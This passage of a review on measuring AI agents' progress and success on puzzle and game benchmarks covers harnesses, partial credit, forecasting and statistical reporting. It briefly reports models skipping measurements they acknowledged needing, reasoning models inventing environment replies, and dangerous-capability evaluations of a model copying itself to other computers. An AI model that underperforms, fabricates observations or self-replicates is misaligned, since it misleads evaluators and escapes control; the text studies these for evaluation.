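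The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between turns. It also uses *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long history with a summary. Both are general features available to all OpenAI customers. When OpenAI turned them on for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize later found a similar gain in its own runs with GPT-6 Astra.

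In ARC Prize's view, the standard setup shows how models compare when each has the same minimal interface and must decide for itself what to write down. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own compact notation, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The adapter shows how well a model plays with the memory features its provider built for it. Chollet accepted such features in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out software made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He granted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between providers, but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs are public.

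Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including none. In the standard setup, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at the lowest and 35.2% with reasoning off. It may have scored higher with reasoning off than at the lowest setting because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the standard setup keeps. ARC Prize reports each score from a single run, so differences of one or two points among the adapter scores mean little.

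Comparing scores across the columns exaggerates the progress between models. After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects one such report. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Even that column isn't perfectly uniform. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records that the standard prompt was rewritten for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, to invite the model to carry notes forward.

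Scores on the public and semi-private games aren't interchangeable. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier, but its testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard scores were 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the technical report's description.

### What code tools add

Neither setup lets the model run code. With a code interpreter, an agent can write its own copy of a game and test plans there, and none of those trial moves count as actions. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra do this in PRO-LONG, a setup with a sandbox for running programs. In the maze game tu93, the agent wrote a program to find routes, added the rules for combat, then modelled the guards' patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model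 and its tools, since the human testers had neither an interpreter nor a scratch pad.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, a setup in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks them against past moves and plans inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the standard setup and 38.3% with OpenAI's memory features. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 98.98%. Both figures are higher because the researchers replayed every game that scored below 80, with a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better score.

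Open models have benefited too. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's contest. It used a compressed open model that ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. The agent tested ideas in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs, which it could still use after its context filled up. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

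Access to code doesn't guarantee a high score, however. In May 2026, a version of the agent software OpenClaw with memory and code tools scored 5.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. A setup designed for particular games may also fail on others. For the technical report, researchers built setups around three public games, then tried them on the full public set. With a setup from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on another game, bp35. ARC Prize keeps purpose-built setups off its official leaderboard because their scores partly measure the ingenuity of the people who built them.

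### Grasping the game or not

With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that AI would remain less efficient than people even when it could finish the games. ARC Prize now describes "a more binary-like pattern" in frontier models, which generally play a game about as efficiently as a person if they understand how it works and get stuck if they don't.

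If this is right, efficiency now makes little difference to the best models' scores. An agent that completes each level either at human pace or not at all scores about 1 or 0 on each, so its RHAE is roughly the weighted share of levels it completes. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in the standard setup would mean it completed levels carrying about 63% of the weight. ARC Prize published the comparison with human action counts only for the adapter runs, so this remains a guess.

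The test's rules may also make the pattern look sharper than it is. A run ends at five times the number of human actions, so an agent that would have won a level at six times counts as failing it. Slow wins do occur below that limit, as on Claude Opus 4.7's first level in ar25. ARC Prize restricts the finding to frontier models and says brute-force approaches still need many more actions.

In its analysis of 160 earlier runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In cd82, Claude found by its fourth action that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never connected the two actions and scored 0%. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, in which the player has to combine keys, as if it were the arcade game Breakout.

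Researchers disagree about whether such failures come from perception or reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well agents do. The technical report argues that perception can't be the limit, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on tr87 in one setup and 97.1% in the Duke setup, although it received the same kind of grid in both. But the Duke setup let the model process its observations with Python, which could have helped it recognise objects as well as plan, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

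## Does partial progress predict later success?

Partial progress might help forecast whether the current run will succeed, whether the same model will solve the puzzle on another attempt, or whether a later model will. These forecasts need different evidence. An agent that has just opened the drawer in the five-step room may well get out with its remaining moves, but we can infer little from the open drawer about what next year's model will do.

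### The chance of success from here

Within a run, the ideal progress score would be the probability that the agent solves the puzzle from its current position. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, define this as

p(h) = P(the run ends in success, given h),

where h is everything the agent has seen and done so far. By this measure, the Sokoban run with three boxes on targets and the fourth stuck in a corner scores 0. An agent that has seen the code 3913 and then reset the room scores close to 1, provided it has a move left. The score depends on the agent and its remaining budget as well as on the puzzle, so two agents in the same position can have different scores.

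A milestone score usually rises during a run, but the average of p(h), the probability of eventual success given the run so far, stays constant over many runs. If an agent solves the puzzle in 30% of its runs, p starts at 0.3, then moves towards 1 in the runs that succeed and towards 0 in those that fail. A sharp drop in p shows where the agent went wrong.

Milestones are a rough substitute. Suppose the agent opens the drawer in 60 of 100 runs and escapes in 30 of those 60, but never escapes without opening it. Its chance of success is 30% at the start and 50% once the drawer is open. Reaching any necessary milestone raises the chance of success, because the runs that miss it can't succeed. It is therefore unsurprising that successful runs reached more milestones than failed ones. Differences in task difficulty can strengthen this pattern, as they probably did in Multi-step SWE.

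Evaluators can estimate p directly by *replaying*. They save the environment and the agent's history at some point, then let the agent continue from there many times. If 5 of 20 continuations succeed, the estimate is 25%, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/20), or about 10 percentage points. If none succeed, the true chance could still be as high as 14%. Each point in each run needs its own set of continuations, so the method takes a lot of compute.

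A method that takes less computation is to train a *critic*, a model that learns from finished runs to predict how an unfinished one will turn out. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary critics, which predict future reward, in a household simulation and a shopping task. They stopped runs at various points, sampled several possible next actions, and replayed each one several times to see how well it turned out. They then checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the replays did. Agreement was close to chance at the points furthest from the end of the run, where a forecast would be most useful. Some of the disagreement may come from the replays, since a few continuations give only a rough estimate of an action's value.

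Liu and colleagues then gave the critic a second output that predicts the chance of success. During training, an action earns credit if it raises this predicted chance, and the credit gets less weight when the predictions are unreliable. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B completed 49.1% of its attempts at AppWorld's tasks after this training, and 39.9% without the success prediction. The predictions therefore help with training. But the ranking test covered only ordinary critics, so it doesn't show whether the new critic can tell good early moves from bad ones.

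### NetHack and human win rates

In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) based a progress score on success probabilities, without using replays or a critic. Their benchmark includes NetHack, a game in which the player descends through a dungeon of more than 50 levels, finds an amulet and carries it back to the surface. A player who dies has to start a new game. Winning scores range from a few hundred thousand points to several million, so the game's own score doesn't show how close a player is to winning.

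The researchers turned instead to a large collection of games played by people. For each dungeon level, they calculated the share of players who went on to win after reaching it. They did the same for each experience level, which measures how strong the character has become. If a run's deepest dungeon level is d and its highest experience level is x, then

progress = the larger of W(d) and W(x),

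where W is the human win rate after reaching that level. The starting levels count as 0 and a win counts as 1.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the measure, describing it as "human-like game progress". That description is fair because the win rates are forecasts for human players. A person who gets deep into the dungeon has usually collected equipment and gained strength on the way. An agent could run down the stairs with a weak character and earn the same W(d), and its low experience level wouldn't reduce the score because only the larger value counts.

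The score also reflects the best position an agent has reached so far. An agent that dies at a point from which 20% of people win keeps its score of 0.20, although it can no longer win.

In 2024, the best model in BALROG, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best single run on the public leaderboard has since reached 20.61%, by GPT-6 Astra. To test whether the score forecasts agents' wins, researchers would have to collect many runs that reached 20% and see whether about a fifth of them won. None of the runs in these studies ended in a win, so the score describes how far agents got by human standards, and nobody knows whether it predicts their wins.

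### Multiplying the milestones

Safety researchers want such forecasts because a developer may need to know whether a model has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing a dangerous task, such as copying itself to other computers. At that rate, seeing one success takes 1,000 complete runs on average.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get the answer from fewer runs by using milestones. They started the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, measured how often it reached the next, and multiplied the rates:

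P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ after M₁) × … × P(Mₙ after M₁ to Mₙ₋₁).

An evaluator can estimate the overall success rate by measuring the success rate of each step separately and multiplying the results. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with a probability of 5%, so its overall success rate is 0.25%. In 100 complete runs, the evaluator will probably see no successes, and only about five runs will reach the second half. With 100 attempts at each half, which use about the same resources, the variance of the estimate is nearly ten times smaller.

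When an agent couldn't pass a milestone at all, the researchers had a human expert help. At every step, the model proposed many continuations, which the software sorted by how likely the model was to produce them. The expert chose the first one that would make progress. The further down the list the expert went, the more *bits* of help the agent received. If the help totaled b bits, the agent's estimated probability of success was 2⁻ᵇ.

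Other researchers later tested both methods on ten small tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could solve often enough for a direct comparison, with 100 runs of each. These are the results for five of the tasks:

| Task | Right final answer | Every step right, in order | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Freon calculation | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
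| Puzzle trail through folders | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40% | 30% | 36% | 5% |
| Modify a script twice | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone estimates agreed with the direct measurements in nine of the ten tasks when a run had to submit every intermediate result correctly and in order. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low by more than their margin of error in seven of the ten. Agents had found solutions that skipped some of the chosen milestones, much as GPT-5.4 escaped from some rooms in AgentEscapeBench without resolving every node. In a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating success is worse than overestimating it because it makes the model look safer than it is.

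The script-modifying task shows another weakness. Only 7 of 100 attempts passed its first milestone, all with poor solutions. Attempts that continued from those solutions mostly failed, which gave an estimated overall success rate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second half from a solution written by a person, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The measured rate was 1%, but that was a single success in 100 runs, too few to tell which estimate was closer. Still, the forty-fold difference shows how much the estimate depends on the quality of the solution at the milestone, which a yes-or-no record leaves out.

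The expert estimates had almost no relation to the agents' real success rates. Accepting the model's most likely suggestion counts as one bit even when the suggestion is good, so every trivial step halves the estimate. The doubling task has eight steps, which gives an estimate of 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%, although the agent nearly always succeeded.

The same researchers tried a correction in which the expert records what share of the proposals would make progress. This gave a sensible 98% for the doubling task but only 24% for the freon task, where the agent got every step right in 58% of runs. They concluded that only complete runs were reliable enough for critical decisions.

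### When an agent does worse on the whole than on the parts

A forecast based on separate skills can also be too high. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) found that models often used a skill less carefully when it was part of a larger task.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers predicted how well each model should do as follows:

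1. They asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors.
2. They simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added errors from step 1 to the true heights and picked the two blocks that appeared tallest.
3. They compared the simulated towers with the ones the model actually built, and with towers of two random blocks.

They call the result *goal-directedness*:

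goal-directedness = (actual height − random height) ÷ (predicted height − random height).

If random towers average 15 cm, the predicted height is 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measuring ability allows.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on this task. All eight took fewer measurements per block than when measuring was the only task. In a related task with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers but didn't bring them up to the predicted height. The longer conversation in the larger task didn't explain the shortfall.

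The gap varied by skill. In another task, the model planned two towers of nearly equal height, then built them while the environment sometimes randomly changed the model's actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their separate skills predicted. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the other models at the combined task.

The calculation assumes that a model can combine the skills, and judging from the logs, the models nearly always could. All the tasks took place in one simulated world of blocks, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current agents. Still, a developer can't assume that an agent will decode a note in the middle of an escape room as carefully as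 it does in a test of decoding alone.

### From one attempt to the next

An agent's score on one attempt is a noisy predictor of its score on the next, even when the agent is unchanged. Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 five times on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its average score was 41.2%, but counting only the best attempt at each game gave 60.1%.

The average success rate over many puzzles can also be a poor predictor of success on any one of them. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier test on retail tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts, and in all eight of eight attempts on 25% of the tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard for GPT-4o, that 25% would have been about 1.9%, so it probably solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Past attempts at the same puzzle would then predict success on it much better than the overall success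 rate.

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 office, research and programming tasks of different lengths, with three attempts per task. Partial credit for programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but for document processing only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some models moved several places in the ranking between medium and very long tasks. An agent's progress on short puzzles may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it does on long ones, even relative to other agents.

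Memory also changes the forecast, because an agent that remembers earlier attempts can learn from them. Fox and colleagues' setup, PRO-LONG, saves every observation and action in a log that the agent can search with code. They had agents play NetHack in series of five games, using the same random seed to generate the dungeon. GPT-5.6's best score in each series averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The best of several games will usually exceed the first even if the agent learns nothing, so the difference between the two versions is stronger evidence of learning than improvement over the first game.

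Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly in its early games whether or not it had the log. Over 15 series with the log, its highest score then rose from 12.6% to 37.9% in the fourth and fifth games, an improvement that its early scores did not predict.

### From one model to the next

The longest-running dispute is about whether progress in weaker models can predict success in stronger ones. Researchers had noticed that some abilities seemed to be absent in small language models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. By the chain arithmetic, an answer with L symbols, each right with probability p, is right as a whole with probability of about pᴸ. For an answer with ten symbols, this gives:

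| Each symbol right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

A steady improvement in p looks like years of no progress followed by a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong symbols, the improvement with model size became smooth.

But the whole answer may be what matters. The keypad in the five-step room rejects 3914 however smoothly the model's accuracy on each digit has improved, so the rate at which models open the door can still jump. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation helps forecast that jump only if a dependable formula converts partial scores into success rates. The formula pᴸ isn't dependable for long puzzles. For example, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made similar progress in the 25-node escape rooms but had very different success rates.

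Hu and colleagues avoided the conversion by measuring very small success rates directly. Their method, *PassUntil* (2023), samples answers until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K, with a relative error of roughly 1/√r. Small models that appeared to score zero on ordinary tests had tiny success rates that rose with model size. From these rates, they predicted the coding score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, with a deviation of 0.05%. They also found cases where success rose faster than the standard curve, so finer measurement didn't make every jump predictable.

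PassUntil is practical for short answers but hardly practical for long puzzles. At a success rate of one in 10,000, it needs about 10,000 attempts per success. GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 run cost $342 per game, so 10,000 attempts at that price would cost $3.4 million. Very small success rates are also hard to interpret because they could come from lucky guesses. Random guesses at a four-digit keypad code, for example, would also succeed one time in 10,000.

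Partial credit doesn't necessarily make scores rise smoothly from one model to the next. The best ARC-AGI-3 score in the standard setup went from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, even though the scoring gives credit for each level.

In one recent case, partial progress by one model came before full success by another. The blogger derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes a homemade text dungeon that no model had completed. Claude Fable 5 worked out its rotating room in two of three trials but didn't finish, and Claude Opus 5 then completed the whole dungeon. But derekjames had changed the test setup the night before, after four months of adding tools such as a map and a list of hypotheses, so the success could be due to the new model, the new setup or both. Understanding the rotating room was also only part of the task. *claude opus 5 just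 beat my text based adventure game* explains that the agent also had to carry three keys to one room and open three locks. And a single dungeon isn't enough to show how often such progress comes before a solution.

The best-supported forecasts are narrow. Replaying an agent from a saved position measures its chance of success directly, as long as the model, test setup and budget stay the same. Multiplying milestone rates can work when every solution must pass through the milestones in order, though the estimate still depends on the state in which the agent starts each stage. Earlier attempts at the same puzzle are useful evidence if the agent starts afresh each time, but less useful if it remembers them. PassUntil's prediction across model sizes is encouraging, but it concerned short coding problems and a planned series of similar models. Successive puzzle agents often differ in training,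 tools and memory at once.

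## How should success and partial credit be reported?

The same runs can produce several different winners, depending on which numbers the evaluator publishes. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gave four models 50 tasks in simulated banks, with eight attempts per task. In half of the tasks, the agent works with a simulated colleague who supplies information, reviews requests and sometimes changes the instructions. On those 25 tasks, each of the four models comes first on at least one measure (in bold):

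| Measure | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a full pass | 36.5% | **44.0%** | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Mean reward, GPT-6.1 Sol as judge | 0.510 | **0.538** | 0.426 | 0.439 |
| Mean reward, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | **0.571** | 0.566 | 0.422 | 0.465 |
| Tasks passed at least once in eight | 76% | 72% | **88%** | 56% |
| Tasks passed all eight times | 4% | 8% | 0% | **20%** |

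The reward is a progress score from 0 to 1 that combines automatic checks with a judge model's verdicts. It drops to 0 if the attempt fails any mandatory requirement, such as getting approval before a payment. A reward of 1 counts as a full pass.

A different model had the highest mean reward when Opus regraded the saved attempts, although the two judges agreed on 96.4% of verdicts. Opus raised its own average by 0.028 and Gemini's by 0.061. A few verdicts can change the ranking because a single mandatory requirement may decide whether an attempt gets 0 or more than 0.9. Gemini's gain totals 12 points over 200 attempts, which about 13 such changes would produce. The success rate changed less, and Opus had the most full passes under both judges. But Rupawalla found all the differences on these 25 tasks statistically inconclusive, so the results don't establish which model is best on either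 measure under either judge.

### What an average conceals

On the other 25 tasks, where the agent works without the colleague, Gemini had a higher mean reward than Opus (0.513 against 0.438) but fewer full passes (77 against 84). Gemini had 95 attempts with a reward of 0, 28 with a reward between 0 and 1, and 77 with a reward of 1, while Opus had 112, 4 and 84. The partial rewards averaged about 0.9 for both models, so Gemini's higher mean comes from its 24 additional near misses.

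The mean can be just as misleading on a single task. Gemini averaged 0.922 on a task about a seasonal loan without one full pass, because it failed a status-reporting requirement in all eight attempts. It averaged less, 0.875, on a task about late charges, where it had seven full passes and one 0. Someone choosing a model for the loan task would want to know that Gemini never fully passed it.

### Counting 95% as solved

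Some evaluators turn a progress score into a success rate by setting a pass mark. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, built 46 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, including series of Sokoban levels, Rush Hour boards and corrupted sudokus. The reward, R, is the weighted share of the subtasks that a run completed, and some subtasks can earn partial credit. Li and colleagues count a run as passed if R is at least 0.95, and also report the stricter result:

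| | R of at least 0.95 | R of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Grok 4.5) | 28.3% (13 of 46 tasks) | 19.6% (9 of 46) |
| Average of 17 models | 6.4% (50 of 782 runs) | 3.2% (about 25 of 782) |

About half of the runs that passed had therefore left something undone. The effect of the pass mark also varies by task. In the five-step room, a run that misses any step scores 0.8 or less, so a pass mark of 0.95 still requires every step. But if the designer split the room into 20 equal milestones, an agent that obtained 3913 and never entered it would score 19/20, or 0.95, and pass with the door still locked. Giving the final goal extra weight can prevent this, but Li and colleagues do so only in some tasks.

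A pass mark below 1 is reasonable where a task has no clear finish, such as a chess game against a far stronger program, scored by how long the agent survives. For a puzzle with a definite solution, such a pass mark counts near misses as successes.

### The best of several attempts

Another choice is whether to average the attempts or keep the best one. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, propose a best-of-k score. If pᵢⱼ is the final progress of run j on task i, and there are N tasks, then

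MaxProgressRate@k = (1/N) Σᵢ max(pᵢ₁, …, pᵢₖ).

Best-so-far credit takes the highest moment within a run, while this score takes the highest of k complete runs. It therefore rises with k for any agent whose results vary. Suppose a steady agent opens the drawer in the five-step room every time and then stops, while an erratic agent escapes in one run out of five and otherwise only reads the note:

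| | Average progress | Expected best of 5 | Expected best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Erratic agent | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The erratic agent's 0.99 and 0.36 both correctly describe the same behaviour, but one agent's best of 20 isn't comparable with another agent's average. Best-of-k scores with different values of k aren't comparable either.

Chong and colleagues found such a reversal on a set of easy airline-booking tasks, with 20 attempts each and a simulated customer who gives clear information. GPT-4o-mini had a higher average score than Mistral Large (0.70 versus 0.65) but a lower best-of-20 score (0.90 versus 1.00). The researchers point out that best-of-20 could hardly distinguish the six models, since five of them scored 1.00.

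A high best-of-k score is especially weak evidence when the puzzle never changes. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's successful actions on two computer-use tests, then replayed them with a small script that didn't read the screen. On OSWorld, the script succeeded in 71.1% of tasks and the model in 70.6%. On the researchers' own test, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script succeeded in only 6.9% and the model in 45.7%.

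They also prove that if a task always starts in the same state and responds the same way, the script's expected success rate equals the model's pass@k. In the five-step room, the script would need only one recorded action, entering 3913.

### How much a few runs can show

An agent that never solves a puzzle may still be able to. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of no success in 30 runs is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

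p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

If an agent fails all 30 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 10%, using the approximation 3/n for n runs without a success. An agent that solves the puzzle about once in eleven attempts could therefore still score zero.

When no runs succeed, the usual textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p over n runs, fails because it equals zero. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, which stays reasonable when all or none of the runs succeed. With no successes, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 11.4% for 30 runs.

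The runs an evaluator makes determine what the bound applies to. Thirty runs of one puzzle limit the success rate on that puzzle but provide almost no evidence about other puzzles, which may be much easier or harder. For this reason, *EpiBench* (2026), a test of agents on biological data analysis, averages the three attempts at each task and then calculates intervals over tasks.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let B be the variance of the true success rates between puzzles, and W the average variance between runs of the same puzzle. With N puzzles and R runs of each, the variance of the overall success rate is

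B/N + W/(N × R).

More runs per puzzle shrink only the second term. Opus's passes on the 25 Bank-World tasks without the colleague give B of about 0.158 and W of about 0.093. Its success rate there was 42%, and the formula gives these 95% margins of error for different designs:

| Design | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 25 tasks, 1 attempt each | ±19.6 |
| 25 tasks, 8 attempts each | ±16.1 |
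| 25 tasks, unlimited attempts | ±15.6 |
| 200 tasks, 1 attempt each | ±6.9 |

The second and fourth designs both use 200 attempts, but the one with more tasks is more than twice as precise. If we care only about these 25 tasks, not others like them, the first term disappears and eight attempts per task give a margin of ±4.2.

Rupawalla obtained nearly the same result with a *cluster bootstrap*, which draws 25 tasks at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, keeps each task's eight attempts together, and records the success rate. Over 20,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of success rates ran from 26.5% to 58.0%. Treating the 200 attempts as independent would have given a range of about 35% to 49%.

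Puzzles can also be related, as levels of the same game are. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends resampling whatever the claim generalises over. For a claim about new games, the resampling therefore needs to include variation between games. The paper also recommends comparing two agents on the same puzzles, because differences in puzzle difficulty then largely cancel out.

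Several influential agent benchmarks report no uncertainty intervals. *FlyAOC* (2026) names SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld among them and attributes the omission to the cost of long runs.

A small lead in success rate can reflect a difference of one or two puzzles. In LongPuzzleBench, Zhang and colleagues ran each agent once on each of 16 objectives. Kimi K3 led DeepSeek 4.1 Flash on success, 56.7% to 53.9%, but trailed on progress, 67.2% to 74.9%. The success rate is an average over six games, so an objective counts for 8.3 points in a game with two objectives and 5.6 points in a game with three. The 2.8-point gap would arise if the agents' results were the same except that Kimi K3 alone solved one objective in a two-objective game and DeepSeek alone solved one in a three-objective game.

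### When progress scores save runs

Progress scores can separate two agents with fewer runs, but how many fewer depends on the puzzle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly

runs per agent = 7.85 × (v₁ + v₂)/d²,

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of a single run's score for each agent, and d is the difference between their average scores. Take two agents that complete each step of a chain with probabilities of 90% and 95%:

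| Puzzle | Runs per agent, using success | Runs per agent, using chain progress |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 47 | 42 |
| 50 steps | 116 | 34 |

On the 20-step puzzle, the two agents succeed fairly often (in 12% and 36% of runs), so measuring progress only slightly reduces the number of runs needed. On the 50-step puzzle, they succeed in 0.5% and 8% of runs, and measuring progress reduces the number needed by more than two thirds.

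Comparing progress scores shows the difference in milestones completed, which can be much smaller than the difference in success rates. Suppose two agents always complete the first 19 steps of a 20-step puzzle, but one completes the last step in 20% of runs and the other in 60%. Their success rates differ by 40 points and their progress scores by 2. If the milestones also leave out something essential, such as keeping the puzzle solvable, more runs will make the progress estimate more precise without correcting that error.

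### One headline number or two?

The table of four winners is the best argument for reporting a single number. When a report contains five measures, every developer can advertise the one that suits its model. An evaluator who names the main measure before the runs begin removes that choice. Naming one in advance also limits false discoveries, because the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. Rupawalla, for example, had to correct for 24 comparisons. *EpiBench* reports the scores for parts of an answer only as diagnostics, outside the benchmark score.

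Li and colleagues argue for reporting progress as well. Ten of their 17 models completed no task in full, so all ten tie for last on a strict success rate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed nothing even at the looser threshold of 0.95, but it came close five times, once scoring 0.94. Across all models, 90 runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, compared with 50 that passed. The researchers expect such near misses to show improvement before the success rate does, but have not tested this on later models.

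The two measures can also reflect different strengths. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 362 command-line tasks that often began with outdated or conflicting records. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest partial credit, 0.82, but came fourth on full success with 40.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 led on full success with 45.3% but came fifth on partial credit with 0.79. Guo and colleagues found a similar reversal in their 25-node escape rooms. A developer would probably work on GPT-5.3-Codex's last steps and Claude Opus 4.6's early failures.

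These arguments don't conflict if the success rate is the main result and progress is reported beside it. Success is better suited to be the main result because it means the same thing on any puzzle with a definite solution, while a progress score depends on how someone divided the puzzle into parts. A single score that combines the two also depends on that division.

### Runs that crash

A run that exhausts its budget has failed, but one that ends because a server went down is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues don't score crashed runs. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) had one model that produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs. The paper calculates each result three times: without the runs that lack a usable plan, with all of them counted one way, and with all of them counted the other.

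The same method works for puzzles. If an agent solves 40 of 100 puzzles and crashes on 10, its success rate is 44% without the crashed runs, 40% if they count as failures and 50% if they count as successes. If one agent still leads another when its own crashes count as failures and the other's count as successes, its lead doesn't depend on how crashes are counted. Reporting only the 44% is the riskiest choice, because crashes, like the timeouts in *Puzzling-Bench*, may happen mostly on hard puzzles.

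### What a report should contain

- The success rate of a single attempt comes first, with the number of puzzles, the number of runs and an interval clustered by puzzle. A pass mark of 0.95 doubled the average success rate in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.
- The progress rule follows, with its milestones and weights, who or what graded them, and whether the score is an average or a best of k. Mistral Large trailed GPT-4o-mini on one and led on the other.
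- The distribution shows how many runs scored 0, something in between, and 1. Gemini's average of 0.922 on the loan task contained no full pass.
- The budget and test setup belong next to the score. Without code, Kimi K3 beat Qwen3.8 Flash in LongPuzzleBench by 56.7% to 53.9%, but when both could write code, Qwen won by 76.1% to 70.6%. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, runs by Tencent's Hy3 averaged 176 minutes under a stated limit of 90.
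- Crashed and timed-out runs need separate counts, and a result under each way of treating the crashes. Li and colleagues break down the causes of failure for 660 runs, but 732 runs missed their pass mark.
- A human or solver baseline needs a description of who played and under what conditions. The human score of 100% in LongPuzzleBench comes from one person, who restarted 52 times on the hardest objective. Where guessing can earn points, as on the four-bit lock, a random player is a necessary baseline too.
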